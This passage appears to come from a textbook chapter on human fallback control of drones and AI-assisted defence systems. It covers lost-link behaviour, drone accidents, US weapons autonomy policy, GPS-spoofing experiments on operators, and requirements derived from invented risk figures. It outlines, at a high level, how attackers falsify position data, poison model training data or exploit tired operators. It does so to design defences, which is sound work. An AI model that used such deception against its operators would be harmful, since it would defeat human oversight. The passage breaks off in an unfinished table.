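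Circling would remove most of the problem for the surveillance aircraft. An aircraft that had lost its link before the planner's error would already be circling and would not follow the new route. If the link failed just as the aircraft turned towards the corridor, the ten-second timer would run out with about 50 of the 60 seconds left. If circling still failed in 5 per cent of cases, perhaps because strong wind carried the aircraft sideways, the contribution of link loss would fall from 0.015 to 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075. Circling would interrupt surveillance about three times per shift, since the four aircraft fly a total of 32 hours. A geofence would take away less surveillance time and would also help when the link works but the operator is too slow.

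An aircraft cannot circle for ever, so the designers might have it fly home after 15 minutes. This can create a new hazard. Suppose that the lengths of outages follow an exponential distribution with the same nine-minute average, and that from a quarter of the patrol area the direct route home crosses the helicopter corridor. The rate of incursions is then

1/10 × e^(−15/9) × 1/4 ≈ 0.0047 per flight hour,

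or about one in 210 flight hours. The lost-link behaviour would send aircraft into the corridor almost five times as often as the faulty planner does, and always when the operator cannot intervene. A stored route around the corridor would prevent this, provided that somebody updates it whenever the corridor moves. The removal test can miss this hazard because it only examines what happens when a function fails, and here every function works as its designers intended.

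### Accidents with military drones

The Washington Post reported in June 2014 that more than 400 large US military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001, and that links had been disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Lost links did not necessarily cause those crashes, since an aircraft whose engine or electrical system fails may lose its link on the way down. The count also excludes outages that ended harmlessly. A designer therefore cannot turn these figures into a probability like the 0.015 in the corridor example and has to rely on the system's own logs.

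Individual cases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong after the link fails. On 13 September 2009, a US fighter shot at a Reaper over Afghanistan because the Reaper's crew had lost control of it and it was heading for Tajikistan. On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its programmed instructions. Operators later regained the link and landed the helicopter. Lost-link behaviour can itself fail, so an analyst should give it a failure probability instead of assuming that it always runs.

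In other accidents, the aircraft crashed because it followed its preset instructions. In March 1999, staff at a test range in Nevada transmitted a flight-termination signal, a command meant to make an out-of-control aircraft destroy itself. A Global Hawk on a test flight over California received the signal, carried out the termination manoeuvre as designed and crashed, although nothing was wrong with it. That December, another Global Hawk landed after an equipment fault and then taxied according to its stored mission plan. The crew had not noticed that the plan set a taxi speed of 155 knots. The aircraft ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed.

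Both Global Hawks belonged to an early test programme, and neither had suffered an ordinary loss of link. But any preset behaviour can go wrong as theirs did, either because a stray signal triggers it at the wrong moment or because it contains a value that nobody has checked. Making the trigger more sensitive protects against runaway aircraft but also causes more needless activations.

### Taking back control

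The return of the link also creates risks. An operator who loses contact may repeat a turn command several times. If the ground station stores those commands and sends them when the link returns, the aircraft could make a turn that was right nine minutes earlier but is now dangerous. Each command should therefore expire after a few seconds, and the display should show the operator when one has expired.

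If another station takes over during an outage and the first operator's link then returns, two people could be sending commands to the same aircraft, each unaware of the other. The aircraft should accept commands from one station at a time, and control should move only when the receiving operator confirms the transfer. The transfer procedure should also include matching the positions of switches and levers, as the Nogales crash showed.

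The operator also needs to know what has changed. For the surveillance aircraft, this includes its position, remaining fuel and current instruction. The software on board cannot supply everything, because the corridor may have moved or a commander may have cancelled the mission while the aircraft was out of contact. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on AI in military systems, that sudden transfers of control are known to produce "automation surprises". If the aircraft keeps circling until the operator is ready, the operator has time to form an accurate picture.

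If the ground antenna serves all four aircraft, they will reconnect at the same time. An operator who needs 45 seconds to review each one will take three minutes to regain control of the last. A demand that begins during those three minutes could easily go unanswered, so the order of review should depend on how close each aircraft is to the corridor.

### Control exercised in advance

Once the link is lost, people can influence a vehicle only through decisions they made earlier, such as limits on where it may operate, for how long and on what type of task. A surveillance aircraft might be limited to filming for 15 minutes in a patrol zone that excludes the corridor. A commander might allow an armed drone to complete an attack on one vehicle that an operator has already selected, within two minutes and inside a small area, but not to look for another target.

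Schraagen argues that limits of this kind keep weapons under human control. He starts from the engineer David Kaber's definition, under which a machine is autonomous only if it can survive in its environment, act independently and set its own goals. No current weapon meets this standard, so Schraagen proposes the term *bounded autonomy*, by analogy with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people reason sensibly but only within a simplified model of the world. A weapon likewise operates on a simplified model and within parameters that people have set.

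Schraagen distinguishes *platform autonomy*, a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets, from *mission autonomy*, which concerns what the weapon should do and under which constraints. People decide the mission and its constraints. A commander orders the task, AI may help plan it, and the commander approves or changes the plan before it goes to the drone. Hundreds of people may take part if we include design, testing, training and the choice of targets. Schraagen compares looking only at the moments after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation made likely.

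On this view a lost link does not end human control, because the limits still apply. But nobody can call off the attack if the situation changes. A school bus may drive into the area, or the crew of the enemy vehicle may surrender, and limits based on what the commander knew at launch do not cover either event. Schraagen's own argument makes this worry more serious. If weapons depend on a simplified model of the situation, and war rarely matches the conditions under which engineers tested them, the model may well be wrong when the link is lost and nobody can correct it.

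Some preset limits do little to protect friendly forces. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against missiles at close range, fire at anything that matches preset values such as speed and angle of approach. Operators set the upper and lower limits, but the guns would also destroy a friendly aircraft that fell within them. A sailor on the ship can watch the system and physically disable it, but when a drone loses its communications link, the limits are the only safeguard left.

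Like a weapon that has lost its communications link, an artillery shell cannot be recalled, yet few people would say that the gunner has lost control of it. The shell lands within a minute or so, which leaves little time for the situation to change. Suppose that an event that would make a commander call off the mission happens about once in 10 hours. The probability of such an event during an outage of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 1 per cent for six minutes, 10 per cent for one hour and 26 per cent for three. Schraagen regards the difference between a guided missile and a *loitering munition*, which circles while searching for a target, as one of degree. That may be right as a definition, but the risk of an outdated order grows the longer the munition circles.

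Limits set in advance therefore control a short, narrow task much better than a long, open-ended one. They work best when abandoning the task is harmless, because designers can then set a strict time limit and accept that the vehicle will often abandon its task unnecessarily.

### AI as the fallback operator

Fixed limits and stored routes cannot cover every situation, so some researchers want AI to make the operator's decisions during an outage. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, propose such a "fallback operator". In their example, the AI at a largely automated port loses contact with its human supervisors as several container ships approach. If the AI stops all docking, the ships queue and waste fuel. If it follows the old schedule, it takes no account of worsening weather or of a ship with an emergency. An AI with more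 authority could change the docking order and reroute ships until people were back in contact.

Jacobsen and colleagues would transfer authority gradually and have the AI prepare people to resume control. The AI would also indicate how certain it was of each decision, for instance by flagging a rerouting made without a weather report. Afterwards, operators could review, adjust or override its decisions in a log. The log would be useful with any lost-link behaviour, since the operator has to find out what happened during the outage.

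Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment, so the benefit is plausible but untested. In the port example, an adaptive plan might avoid the delay that a rigid one causes. In the corridor example, the AI planner itself has failed. If the same planner also stood in for the operator, its error would be a common-cause failure. A separate AI might avoid this, but only if its designers did not rely on the same data and assumptions.

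An adaptive system is also harder to test, because an engineer can check a handful of stored routes against a map but cannot list in advance everything the system might decide. Designers could compromise by letting the AI choose among behaviours that people have already approved, such as landing at one of three sites, and having separate software enforce the limits on area and time. Schraagen could still call this bounded autonomy. But if the AI could also choose new targets during an outage, people would have approved neither the decision nor the options.

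### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, once contained an explicit rule for lost links. The rule appeared in the first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons are supposed to attack only targets chosen by an operator. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected.

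The 2023 edition no longer contains that sentence. It has a more general requirement that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they cannot, they must end it or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 edition had a similar requirement for time but did not mention area.

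A weapon without a link cannot get further input, so under the 2023 wording it must break off once it can no longer stay within its limits. While it stays within them, this requirement does not force it to stop just because the link has failed. The edition therefore relies on control exercised in advance, and designers must make the limits specific enough to be useful. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new edition kept the old list of possible causes of failure, which includes degraded communications and jamming.

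Removing the explicit rule may matter less than it appears to. Under the 2023 edition, a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, even if an operator chooses the targets at all other times. Three senior officials must therefore approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises are among the exceptions, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Even under the 2012 rule, a weapon that did not comply could still go through senior review.

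Neither edition of the directive applies to unarmed platforms, so the hypothetical surveillance aircraft would fall outside it. The aircraft's designers could still adopt the directive's limits on time and area.

The directive's wording may change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Associated Press still described the 2023 edition as current in its report on the memorandum, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

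It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), which reported in December on plans for a new military command for uncrewed systems, does not settle the question because it does not mention the directive. According to the revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News described, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A new directive could therefore give weapons more freedom during an outage, or it could restore an explicit rule. Anyone who writes the directive into a contract should cite the edition by date and check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer one.

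## Cyber attacks and false information

A cyber attack can deceive an operator who is rested, attentive and in contact with the vehicle. If an attacker falsifies an aircraft's reported position in the invented surveillance system, the map may show the aircraft safely on patrol while the real aircraft flies into the helicopter corridor. The display appears to be working, so the operator has no reason to send a turn command.

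The route planner and the operator's map use the same reported position, so if that position is false, both are wrong. The operator can check the machine independently only if they have some information that the attacker has not altered, such as the picture from the aircraft's camera.

False positions have become common near wars. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that disruption of satellite navigation is endemic in conflict zones and that false signals set off terrain warnings in airliners flying at a safe height. According to The Wall Street Journal (2024), a false position nearly sent a private jet into Iran without clearance in September 2023.

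Suppose that the displayed position is false in 0.4 per cent of demands, including those that the attack itself causes by leading an aircraft off course. Suppose also that the operator then fails nine times in ten, because the camera picture or a call from air traffic control only occasionally reveals the error. The contribution to the average probability of failure is

0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036,

which is more than a third of the corridor's limit of 0.01.

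### Four effects on the operator

Analysts can classify attacks by their effect on the operator's information. They then do not need to know the attacker's technique, and they can reuse estimates from ordinary faults with the same effect.

| Effect | What happens in the corridor example | How to model it |
|---|---|---|
| Information withheld | The stray aircraft's track stops updating | A missed signal, unless the display shows the gap |
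| Information delayed | The bend in the track appears late | Extra seconds in the time needed |
| Information falsified | The map shows a stray aircraft on course, or a safe one heading for the corridor | A separate failure probability, plus the chance of a harmful command |
| Information multiplied | Dozens of false alerts hide the real one | Slower noticing, more missed signals and the chance that the operator switches the alerts off |

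False information can lead a conscientious operator to cause the harm. If the map falsely shows an aircraft heading for the corridor, an alert operator will turn it and may send it into the corridor, whereas an inattentive operator would have left it on its safe course.

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated false alerts can lead pilots to turn down or switch off a safety system. Thirty airline pilots flew a simulator in which the collision-avoidance system repeatedly warned them about aircraft that did not exist. They reduced the level of alerts after an average of 4.5 instructions to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. By the end, 26 pilots had reduced the alerts, and 11 of these had switched the system off. Most had recognised the warnings as false, but by silencing them they also lost some or all of their protection against a real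 collision. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, so an unprepared crew might take longer to become suspicious.

### Experiments on noticing a false position

Researchers at Duke University tested whether drone operators could detect a false position by comparing the map with the drone's camera picture. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analyses how the operators did this. The 36 participants supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They also had to steer the drones around hazards and count road intersections in the camera picture.

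During an attack, a drone turned at least 30 degrees off course while the map showed a false position. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, and the participant had to decide whether to take over the drone and send it home. Of the 15 warnings each participant received, 7 were false. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false warnings, without special training in detecting attacks. Those who took longer tended to be less accurate. Supervising six drones instead of three did not significantly affect detection.

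*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) breaks down 641 location checks from the experiment by the cue participants used.

| Cue | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes in terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Roads look like the best cue, but participants chose their own cues and may have used roads where the comparison was easy. Zhu and colleagues identified two dominant strategies in the operators' behaviour, which did not differ significantly in correct detection. Designers therefore have little reason to train everyone in one of them.

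The 78 per cent success rate is for people who had just received a warning and could keep checking until the drone left the map or the session ended. The corridor operator has no warning and only 60 seconds, so an assumed failure rate of nine in ten does not conflict with the Duke results.

The proportion of false warnings also matters. If only one warning in 20 were genuine, operators with the same accuracy would take over about four healthy drones for every attacked one. Alhaddad (2021) also studied attacks on drone operators, in a simulator experiment with 50 participants, but that attack added a fake aircraft nearby and did not change the drone's own position.

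Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave 30 student pilots false navigation data without an alarm. The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, ranging from 42 seconds for the most experienced group to 52 for beginners. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a real attack might leave fewer clues. If the corridor operator needed 46.7 seconds just to realise that something was wrong, only about 13 seconds would be left for everything else.

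In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) tested pilots with airline training. In the attacked group, an instrument falsely indicated that the aircraft had already passed a radio beacon. These pilots made the wrong decision about when to turn in 9 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 22 in the other group. The attacked group had more than six times as many flight hours on average, so inexperience is unlikely to explain its worse results.

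### Putting an adversary into a scenario

An attacker can wait until the operator is tired at the end of a night shift, whereas a random fault is no more likely then. The attacker can also wait for a poor link, and can make several problems occur together. According to the European Defence Agency's annex on AI risks, an enemy who has extracted information about a model may be able to degrade its performance "at a chosen point in time".

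The following estimates use the earlier response-time model, with an attacker who delays position data by another 10 seconds.

| Operator and data | Median response | Failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, normal data | 30 s | 0.010 |
| Tired at the end of a night shift, normal data | 36 s | 0.044 |
| Rested, delayed data | 40 s | 0.088 |
| Tired, delayed data | 46 s | 0.188 |

If such delays occur by chance in 2 per cent of demands, and 10 per cent of demands arrive at the end of a night shift, the two would coincide in 0.2 per cent of demands. This would add only about 0.0004 to the average probability of failure. An attacker can make them coincide every time, and the operator would then fail on almost one demand in five. An attack scenario should therefore use the worst moment the attacker could plausibly choose.

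The enemy also chooses how often to attack. If the four surveillance aircraft fly round the clock, they face about 35 demands a year, so 0.4 per cent of them is one false position in about seven years. One successful attack a month would cause about 11 incursions a year, whereas the limit allows roughly one in three years. Analysts cannot tell from peacetime records which attack rate to expect. They should therefore report the failure probability during an attack, 0.9, alongside the contribution of 0.0036, which depends on a guess about how often the enemy will attack.

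An attacker with unlimited powers would defeat any design, so the scenario also has to state the attacker's limits. For the corridor, an analyst could add these entries to the scenario template:

- *aim*: to bring one aircraft into the corridor unnoticed;
- *knowledge*: the shift times and the position of the corridor;
- *information affected*: the reported position of that aircraft;
- *timing*: the last two hours of a night shift;
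- *information still reliable*: the camera picture and air traffic control's radar.

Elfar and colleagues represent the attacker as a player in a game. The drone moves according to its estimated position, and the attacker shifts the drone's true position only slightly at each step, because automatic checks would detect a larger shift. The drone's strategy cannot depend on the attacker's moves, which stay hidden until the operator confirms the location. Software searches for a route and a schedule of location checks that work against the most damaging attack while limiting the operator's workload.

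In one example, on a map of 100 squares, the drone had no guaranteed chance of reaching its target unless the operator could make more than four checks. The longer the operator waited before the first check, the less likely that check was to be correct. The model leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and the example rules out an attack at the start of the mission. The software can also choose routes on which a false position would be easier to recognise. In a small test, people with enough time to study the pictures found locations on these routes easier to tell apart, but people under tight time limits showed no clear preference.

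### Finding threats across the system's life

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. The analyst starts from the losses and unsafe commands instead of a catalogue of known attacks. The last step is to consider how somebody could deliberately cause each unsafe command, including by changing the information it depends on. For the corridor, the analyst would start from the missing turn command and work back to the map, the source of its positions and any alarm. Each of these needs protection or a second source to check it against. The analysis stays useful when attackers change their techniques, but it does not provide a probability.

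The European Defence Agency's annex describes how enemies may corrupt a model's training data, long before an operator uses the system, so that it makes mistakes in service. Once the system is in operation, they may give it inputs that look normal to a person but mislead the model. The annex warns that people would find it hard to understand what had gone wrong. Faulty hardware or networks can also repeat, delay or corrupt data, so an operator may be unable to tell an attack from a breakdown.

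The annex concentrates on the model and its data. To use it for a human fallback, the analyst has to add how each threat would appear on the operator's display. For instance, an error planted during training might produce a bad route while every position on the map was correct. The operator could still catch that error, but could not catch a false position.

### Remedies and their costs

An independent source of information restores some of the value of the human check. The operator could compare the map with the camera picture for each aircraft every ten minutes, or 192 times per shift. If each check took 20 seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration, the checks would take 64 minutes in total. If operators wrongly rejected 16 per cent of correct positions, as in the Duke experiment, they would raise about 31 false alarms per shift. Operators who had not just received a warning might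 be less suspicious, but even a 1 per cent rate would produce about two false alarms.

Software could instead compare each reported position with radar and alert the operator only when the two disagree. Suppose it makes one comparison a minute for each aircraft, and the normal differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres. A threshold of 150 metres would give about five false alerts per shift, and a threshold of 200 metres about one every eight shifts. With the higher threshold, an attacker could still falsify the position by just under 200 metres without triggering an alert, so the designers would have to keep routes at least 200 metres farther from the corridor.

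If this comparison detected nine in ten false positions, and operators then judged correctly 78 per cent of the time, their failure probability would fall from 0.9 to about 0.3. The contribution to the average would fall from 0.0036 to 0.0012. This estimate is optimistic because the Duke participants did not have to decide within 60 seconds.

Displaying the age and origin of data adds little work if the map dims old positions. It helps with delayed or repeated data, but may not help with a false position that is recent and appears to come from the right source. A strict age limit would also dim the map during every brief interruption of the link, and operators might learn to ignore the dimming.

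Operators also need a rehearsed procedure for when they can't trust the display. It should specify which source to use next, whom to call and when to stop relying on the map. Durieux and colleagues' pilots all suspected a broken instrument, so the procedure should start from something visible, such as a disagreement between map and camera, rather than require operators to diagnose an attack. The European Defence Agency's annex recommends continuous training for people who may have to operate the system when the AI malfunctions, though this training takes time away from other duties.

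A procedure can do harm if a false warning triggers it. In Gontar and colleagues' experiment, a false warning raised pilots' workload from 24 to 37 on a 100-point scale. Three of 11 pilots made a wrong decision, compared with none of the same 11 without a warning. When the attack was real, wrong decisions fell from six in ten without a warning to three in ten with one. Neither difference in decisions was statistically significant. The warning was deliberately vague, and the pilots could not ask for details, so a warning that named the affected instrument might have helped more.

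If nobody can tell which data are correct, the aircraft needs a safe state that does not depend on them. A geofence that uses the false position will calculate that the aircraft is outside the corridor and do nothing. Returning home has the same weakness. In a simulation in *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* (2024), an onboard controller detected an attack that had erased a drone's route and was leading it into a no-fly zone, and sent the drone back to its launch point. The return would be much less reliable if the drone's position were false.

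The surveillance aircraft could instead climb above the corridor's ceiling, using air pressure to measure its height, and circle there. Even if the wind carried it sideways, it would stay above the helicopters. The operator would not have to do anything during the emergency, but each false alarm would interrupt surveillance, and an attacker could prevent surveillance by triggering the climb repeatedly.

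Onboard limits can also block dangerous commands, whoever sends them. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes such a system and notes that it also takes some options away from skilled operators. For example, an operator might want to release a parachute outside its normal conditions to slow a drone before a crash. Engineers can adjust the limits, but loosening them for expert operators may let an attacker use the same commands.

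## Combining the results and writing the requirements

The limit of 0.01 for the helicopter corridor applies to all demands together, so a designer cannot judge the system by assessing fatigue, link loss or false data separately. The analyst groups the demands by the state of the operator, the link and the data at the time of each demand. Each group's contribution to the average is its share of demands multiplied by its probability of failure. All the figures are still invented.

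| Condition | Share of demands | Failure on demand | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator rested | 80% | 0.010 | 0.0080 |
| Operator tired at the end of a night shift | 10% | 0.044 | 0.0044 |
| Long quiet spell | 8% | 0.036 | 0.0029 |
| Link down | 1.5% | 1 | 0.0150 |
| Operator incapacitated | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0010 |
| False position data | 0.4% | 0.9 | 0.0036 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0349 |

The operator fails on about 3.5 per cent of demands, three and a half times the limit. Four aircraft flying round the clock generate about 35 demands a year, which would result in about 1.2 incursions.

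The groups must not overlap, or the analyst will count some demands twice. If a demand occurs when the operator is tired and the link is down, it belongs in the link-down group, because even an alert operator could not have prevented that incursion.

Link loss makes the largest contribution, although it affects only 1.5 per cent of demands. Rested operators contribute nearly twice as much as tired ones because they face eight times as many demands. A programme that focused on the end of the night shift, when operators are slowest, would address an eighth of the problem.

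Now suppose that the operators never made a mistake and were never too slow. The first three contributions would disappear, but the other three would remain:

0.0150 + 0.0010 + 0.0036 = 0.0196.

This is still almost twice the limit, so training alone cannot make the design acceptable. The designers have to change what happens when the operator cannot act or has been deceived.

### A geofence and its common cause with the operator

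A geofence needs neither the link nor the operator. Suppose that it fails on 2 per cent of demands for reasons of its own, and that it uses the same reported position as the route planner and the operator's map. It is then useless against false position data, and the combined probability of failure is

0.02 × (0.0349 − 0.0036) + 0.0036 ≈ 0.0042.

The design now meets the limit, with about one incursion in seven years. About 85 per cent of the remaining risk comes from false position data, a common-cause failure that disables the planner, the operator and the geofence together.

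An analyst who treated the operator and the geofence as independent would have multiplied 0.0349 by 0.02 and obtained 0.0007, which is six times too low. Reliability engineers often describe the dependence with a *beta factor*, β, the share of one safeguard's failures whose cause also disables the other. Here β is 0.0036/0.0349, or about 0.10. With P for the operator's failure probability and G for the geofence's own,

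P(both fail) = β × P + (1 − β) × P × G.

The result cannot fall below β × P, which is 0.0036, however small G becomes. A perfect geofence would therefore be hardly better than one that fails 2 per cent of the time. The designers would gain more by giving the geofence its own position source. In the last row of the following comparison, an attack on the position data deceives this second source one time in ten.

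| Change to the design | Failure on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.035 |
| Aircraft circle when they lose the link | 0.021 |
| Operators never err | 0.020 |
| Geofence that uses the planner's position data | 0.004 |
| Geofence with its own position source | 0.001 |

To find common causes, the analyst can list everything that the planner, the operator and the geofence each depend on, and look for items that appear more than once. Position data are the obvious example here, and others might be the power supply, the software update and the map of the corridor. If a faulty map update moves the corridor's boundary, a geofence that loads the same file will enforce the wrong boundary.

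AI can add common causes of failure that are harder to see. In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when holes in successive barriers line up. Kirwan (2025) warns in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that AI could make the barriers less independent, so that a system has fewer of them than its designers think. For example, if one model plans the routes and a second model trained on the same data checks them, both may miss the same kind of error.

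### Shares of demands and shares of hours

The percentages in the first table are shares of demands because the analyst wants the probability that the operator fails *given that* the machine has failed. With Σ for the sum over all the conditions,

P(H | M) = Σ P(condition | M) × P(H | condition and M).

Duty rosters and link logs measure shares of hours instead. The two are equal only if the machine fails equally often in every condition. In general,

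share of demands = share of hours × demand rate in that condition / average demand rate.

Suppose that storms made the planner's error twice as common in the last hours of the night. Those hours would still make up 10 per cent of the time but would account for 18 per cent of the demands (0.2/1.1). The contribution of tired operators would rise from 0.0044 to 0.0080, even though the operators would be no more tired than before.

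Jamming can have a much larger effect. An enemy who jams the area may cut the link and also disturb the planner's data, which sends an aircraft towards the corridor. Suppose that the link is still down for only 1.5 per cent of flight hours, but that these hours now bring 15 per cent of demands. The other shares shrink in proportion, from 98.5 to 85 per cent, so their contributions are multiplied by 0.863:

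0.15 + 0.863 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.167.

The operator now fails on one demand in six. With the geofence, the false-data contribution is 0.0031 and the total is

0.02 × (0.167 − 0.0031) + 0.0031 ≈ 0.0064.

The design still meets the limit, provided that the jamming does not also block the geofence's own position source. If it does, the total is about 0.153 and the geofence has almost no effect.

Jamming of this kind also increases the number of demands. If the other demands are as frequent as before, the total rises by 16 per cent, so the operator and geofence together must fail on no more than 0.86 per cent of them, instead of 1 per cent. The geofence design also meets this stricter limit.

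Since demands are too rare to count reliably, the analyst has to start from operating hours and look for reasons why the machine would fail more often in some conditions. Weather, jamming, heavy traffic and recent software updates are plausible reasons.

### Wording the requirements

A requirement is useful to a tester if it contains a condition, a threshold and a means of verification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI, recommends that every requirement state how the team will demonstrate it, and calls for meaningful measures of acceptable performance, both in tests and in operation.

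The following thresholds are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Requirement | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: geofence | The aircraft shall reliably avoid the corridor. | With the link working or down, the geofence shall keep an aircraft that heads for the corridor outside it on at least 98 per cent of demands. *Verification:* simulated approaches, then a sample of real flights. |
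| Machine: position source | The geofence shall be secure against cyber attack. | The geofence's position source shall share no receiver, antenna or software with the planner's. *Verification:* inspection of the design, and a test in which engineers feed false signals to the planner's receiver. |
| Displays: alarm | The display shall provide good situational awareness. | When an aircraft turns towards the corridor, an alarm shall name that aircraft within 2 seconds. *Verification:* timed tests at the console. |
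| Staffing: rest | Operators shall be well rested. | No operator shall supervise aircraft after more than 18 hours awake, counted from the last sleep of at least two hours. *Verification:* rosters and a monthly sample of sleep logs. |
| Training: practice | Operators shall be ready for emergencies. | In unannounced simulator demands during the last two hours of a night shift, operators shall turn the aircraft in time in at least 95 per cent of cases each quarter. *Verification:* simulator logs. |
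| Limits of use: patrol area | The system shall not operate in unsuitable conditions. | No aircraft shall fly within 10 kilometres of the corridor while its geofence reports a fault. *Verification:* flight logs, and simulator sessions in which testers introduce a fault. |

The weak versions use words such as "reliably", "good" and "unsuitable", which a supplier and a buyer could both accept in the contract but interpret differently after an accident. The better versions can still be wrong, but people can check whether the system meets them.

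The thresholds come from the calculation. It allows the geofence to fail on 2 per cent of demands, so the geofence must work on at least 98 per cent. Tired operators have an estimated failure probability of 0.044, so they succeed just over 95 per cent of the time. The rest requirement rules out working the first night shift without a nap, since the operator would have been awake for 25 hours by the end of it.

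A supplier could satisfy the alarm requirement with an alarm that sounds constantly, so the designers also need a requirement that limits false alarms, for instance to one in 30 shifts. They should keep the two requirements separate, because a tester has no clear result to report if the system meets only half of a combined requirement.

The manufacturer can build the geofence and the alarm, but only the unit can give operators rest and practice, and a commander has to keep to the limit on the patrol area. If a contract covers only what the manufacturer can deliver, nobody has to meet the assumptions about staff that the calculation depends on.

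The geofence brings a new hazard. If a false position places a safe aircraft near the corridor, the geofence will turn the aircraft, perhaps into the corridor. The UK Ministry of Defence makes teams pass any new hazard from the use of AI back to the engineers responsible for the whole system as a *derived requirement*, one that comes from the design instead of from the customer. The same practice makes sense for hazards that safeguards create. For the geofence, a derived requirement might be to check its position against a second source before turning the aircraft.

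### Tracing each requirement to its scenario

Traceability means that a reader can get from a requirement to the scenario that justifies it, and back again.

| Requirement | Scenario | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | The link fails as the aircraft turns; the operator has lost consciousness | Reduces every contribution except false data to 2 per cent of its value |
| Position source | An attacker has falsified the position shown on the map | Reduces the false-data contribution from 0.0036 to about 0.0004 |
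| Alarm | An alarm sounds when the aircraft turns | Reduces the first three contributions |
| Rest | Base scenario, on a night shift | Reduces the contribution of tired operators |
| Practice | Base scenario, on a night shift | Checks the figure of 0.044 |
| Patrol area | The link fails while the geofence is out of order | Prevents a return to a total of 0.035 |

If somebody later proposes removing the separate position source to save money, the team can look up what it was for. Comparing the requirements with the full set of scenarios also shows that no requirement deals with the faulty map update that sends two aircraft towards the corridor. The designers could add a requirement that a second person compare each new map with the official boundary before anyone loads it.

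In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement from the whole system down to individual lines of code. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that this is often not possible in AI, particularly in machine learning, because the trace breaks at the level that describes how the software will produce the required behaviour. For example, nobody can identify the part of a trained route planner that keeps aircraft out of the corridor. The geofence can be conventional software with fully traceable requirements, which is another reason to give it that task.

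### The European Defence Agency's other requirements

Besides HF-12, which covers modelling, several of the European Defence Agency's 18 human factors requirements are relevant to a human fallback. HF-05 covers defining people's roles at every level of autonomy and in the transitions between levels. HF-08 covers clear feedback on who has control, and HF-13 covers training often enough to maintain operators' competence. Under HF-18, every AI system should be observable, predictable, explainable and directable (people can influence what it does).

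HF-04 concerns a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes without being punished for them. This matters for the corridor because the rest requirement depends on sleep logs, and operators who expect trouble for reporting poor sleep will falsify the logs. Under HF-17, a multidisciplinary team that includes qualified human factors specialists should do the analysis.

None of the 18 items in the list has a threshold. HF-13, for example, specifies only "sufficient frequency", and the project has to decide whether that means every month or every year. Leaving out thresholds is reasonable in a list for all kinds of AI, but a buyer who copies HF-13 into a contract unchanged can hold the supplier to very little.

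The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) cites the codes to show which requirements each use case affects. Each code has a letter, apparently O for opportunity, R for risk or N for neutral. The use case on sensor network failure lists HF-11 to HF-18, all marked R. The one on human control of an armed drone lists nine codes, including HF-12, and the one on command decisions lists HF-06 and HF-08. The other six use cases cite no human factors requirements.

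In the command use case, the working group links HF-08 to the operators' need for a clear view of the system's status. The other two use cases only list the codes at the end, so a reader cannot tell which event led to which code. The drone list also surprisingly omits HF-08, even though the use case describes how operators should know when they have control and when they have given it up, which is the subject of that requirement. It omits HF-13 too, although the operator has to be ready to intervene. A designer can use the lists as a starting point but should go through all 18 requirements for each scenario.

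### Kirwan's questions for design teams

Kirwan, who works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, developed a much more detailed set of 165 requirements for civil aviation. They cover eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system, and 51 of them overlap with guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Kirwan words the requirements as questions. A design team answers each with yes, no, not applicable or "to be decided", and justifies the answer.

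| Matter | European Defence Agency | Kirwan's question, shortened | What the corridor example adds |
|---|---|---|---|
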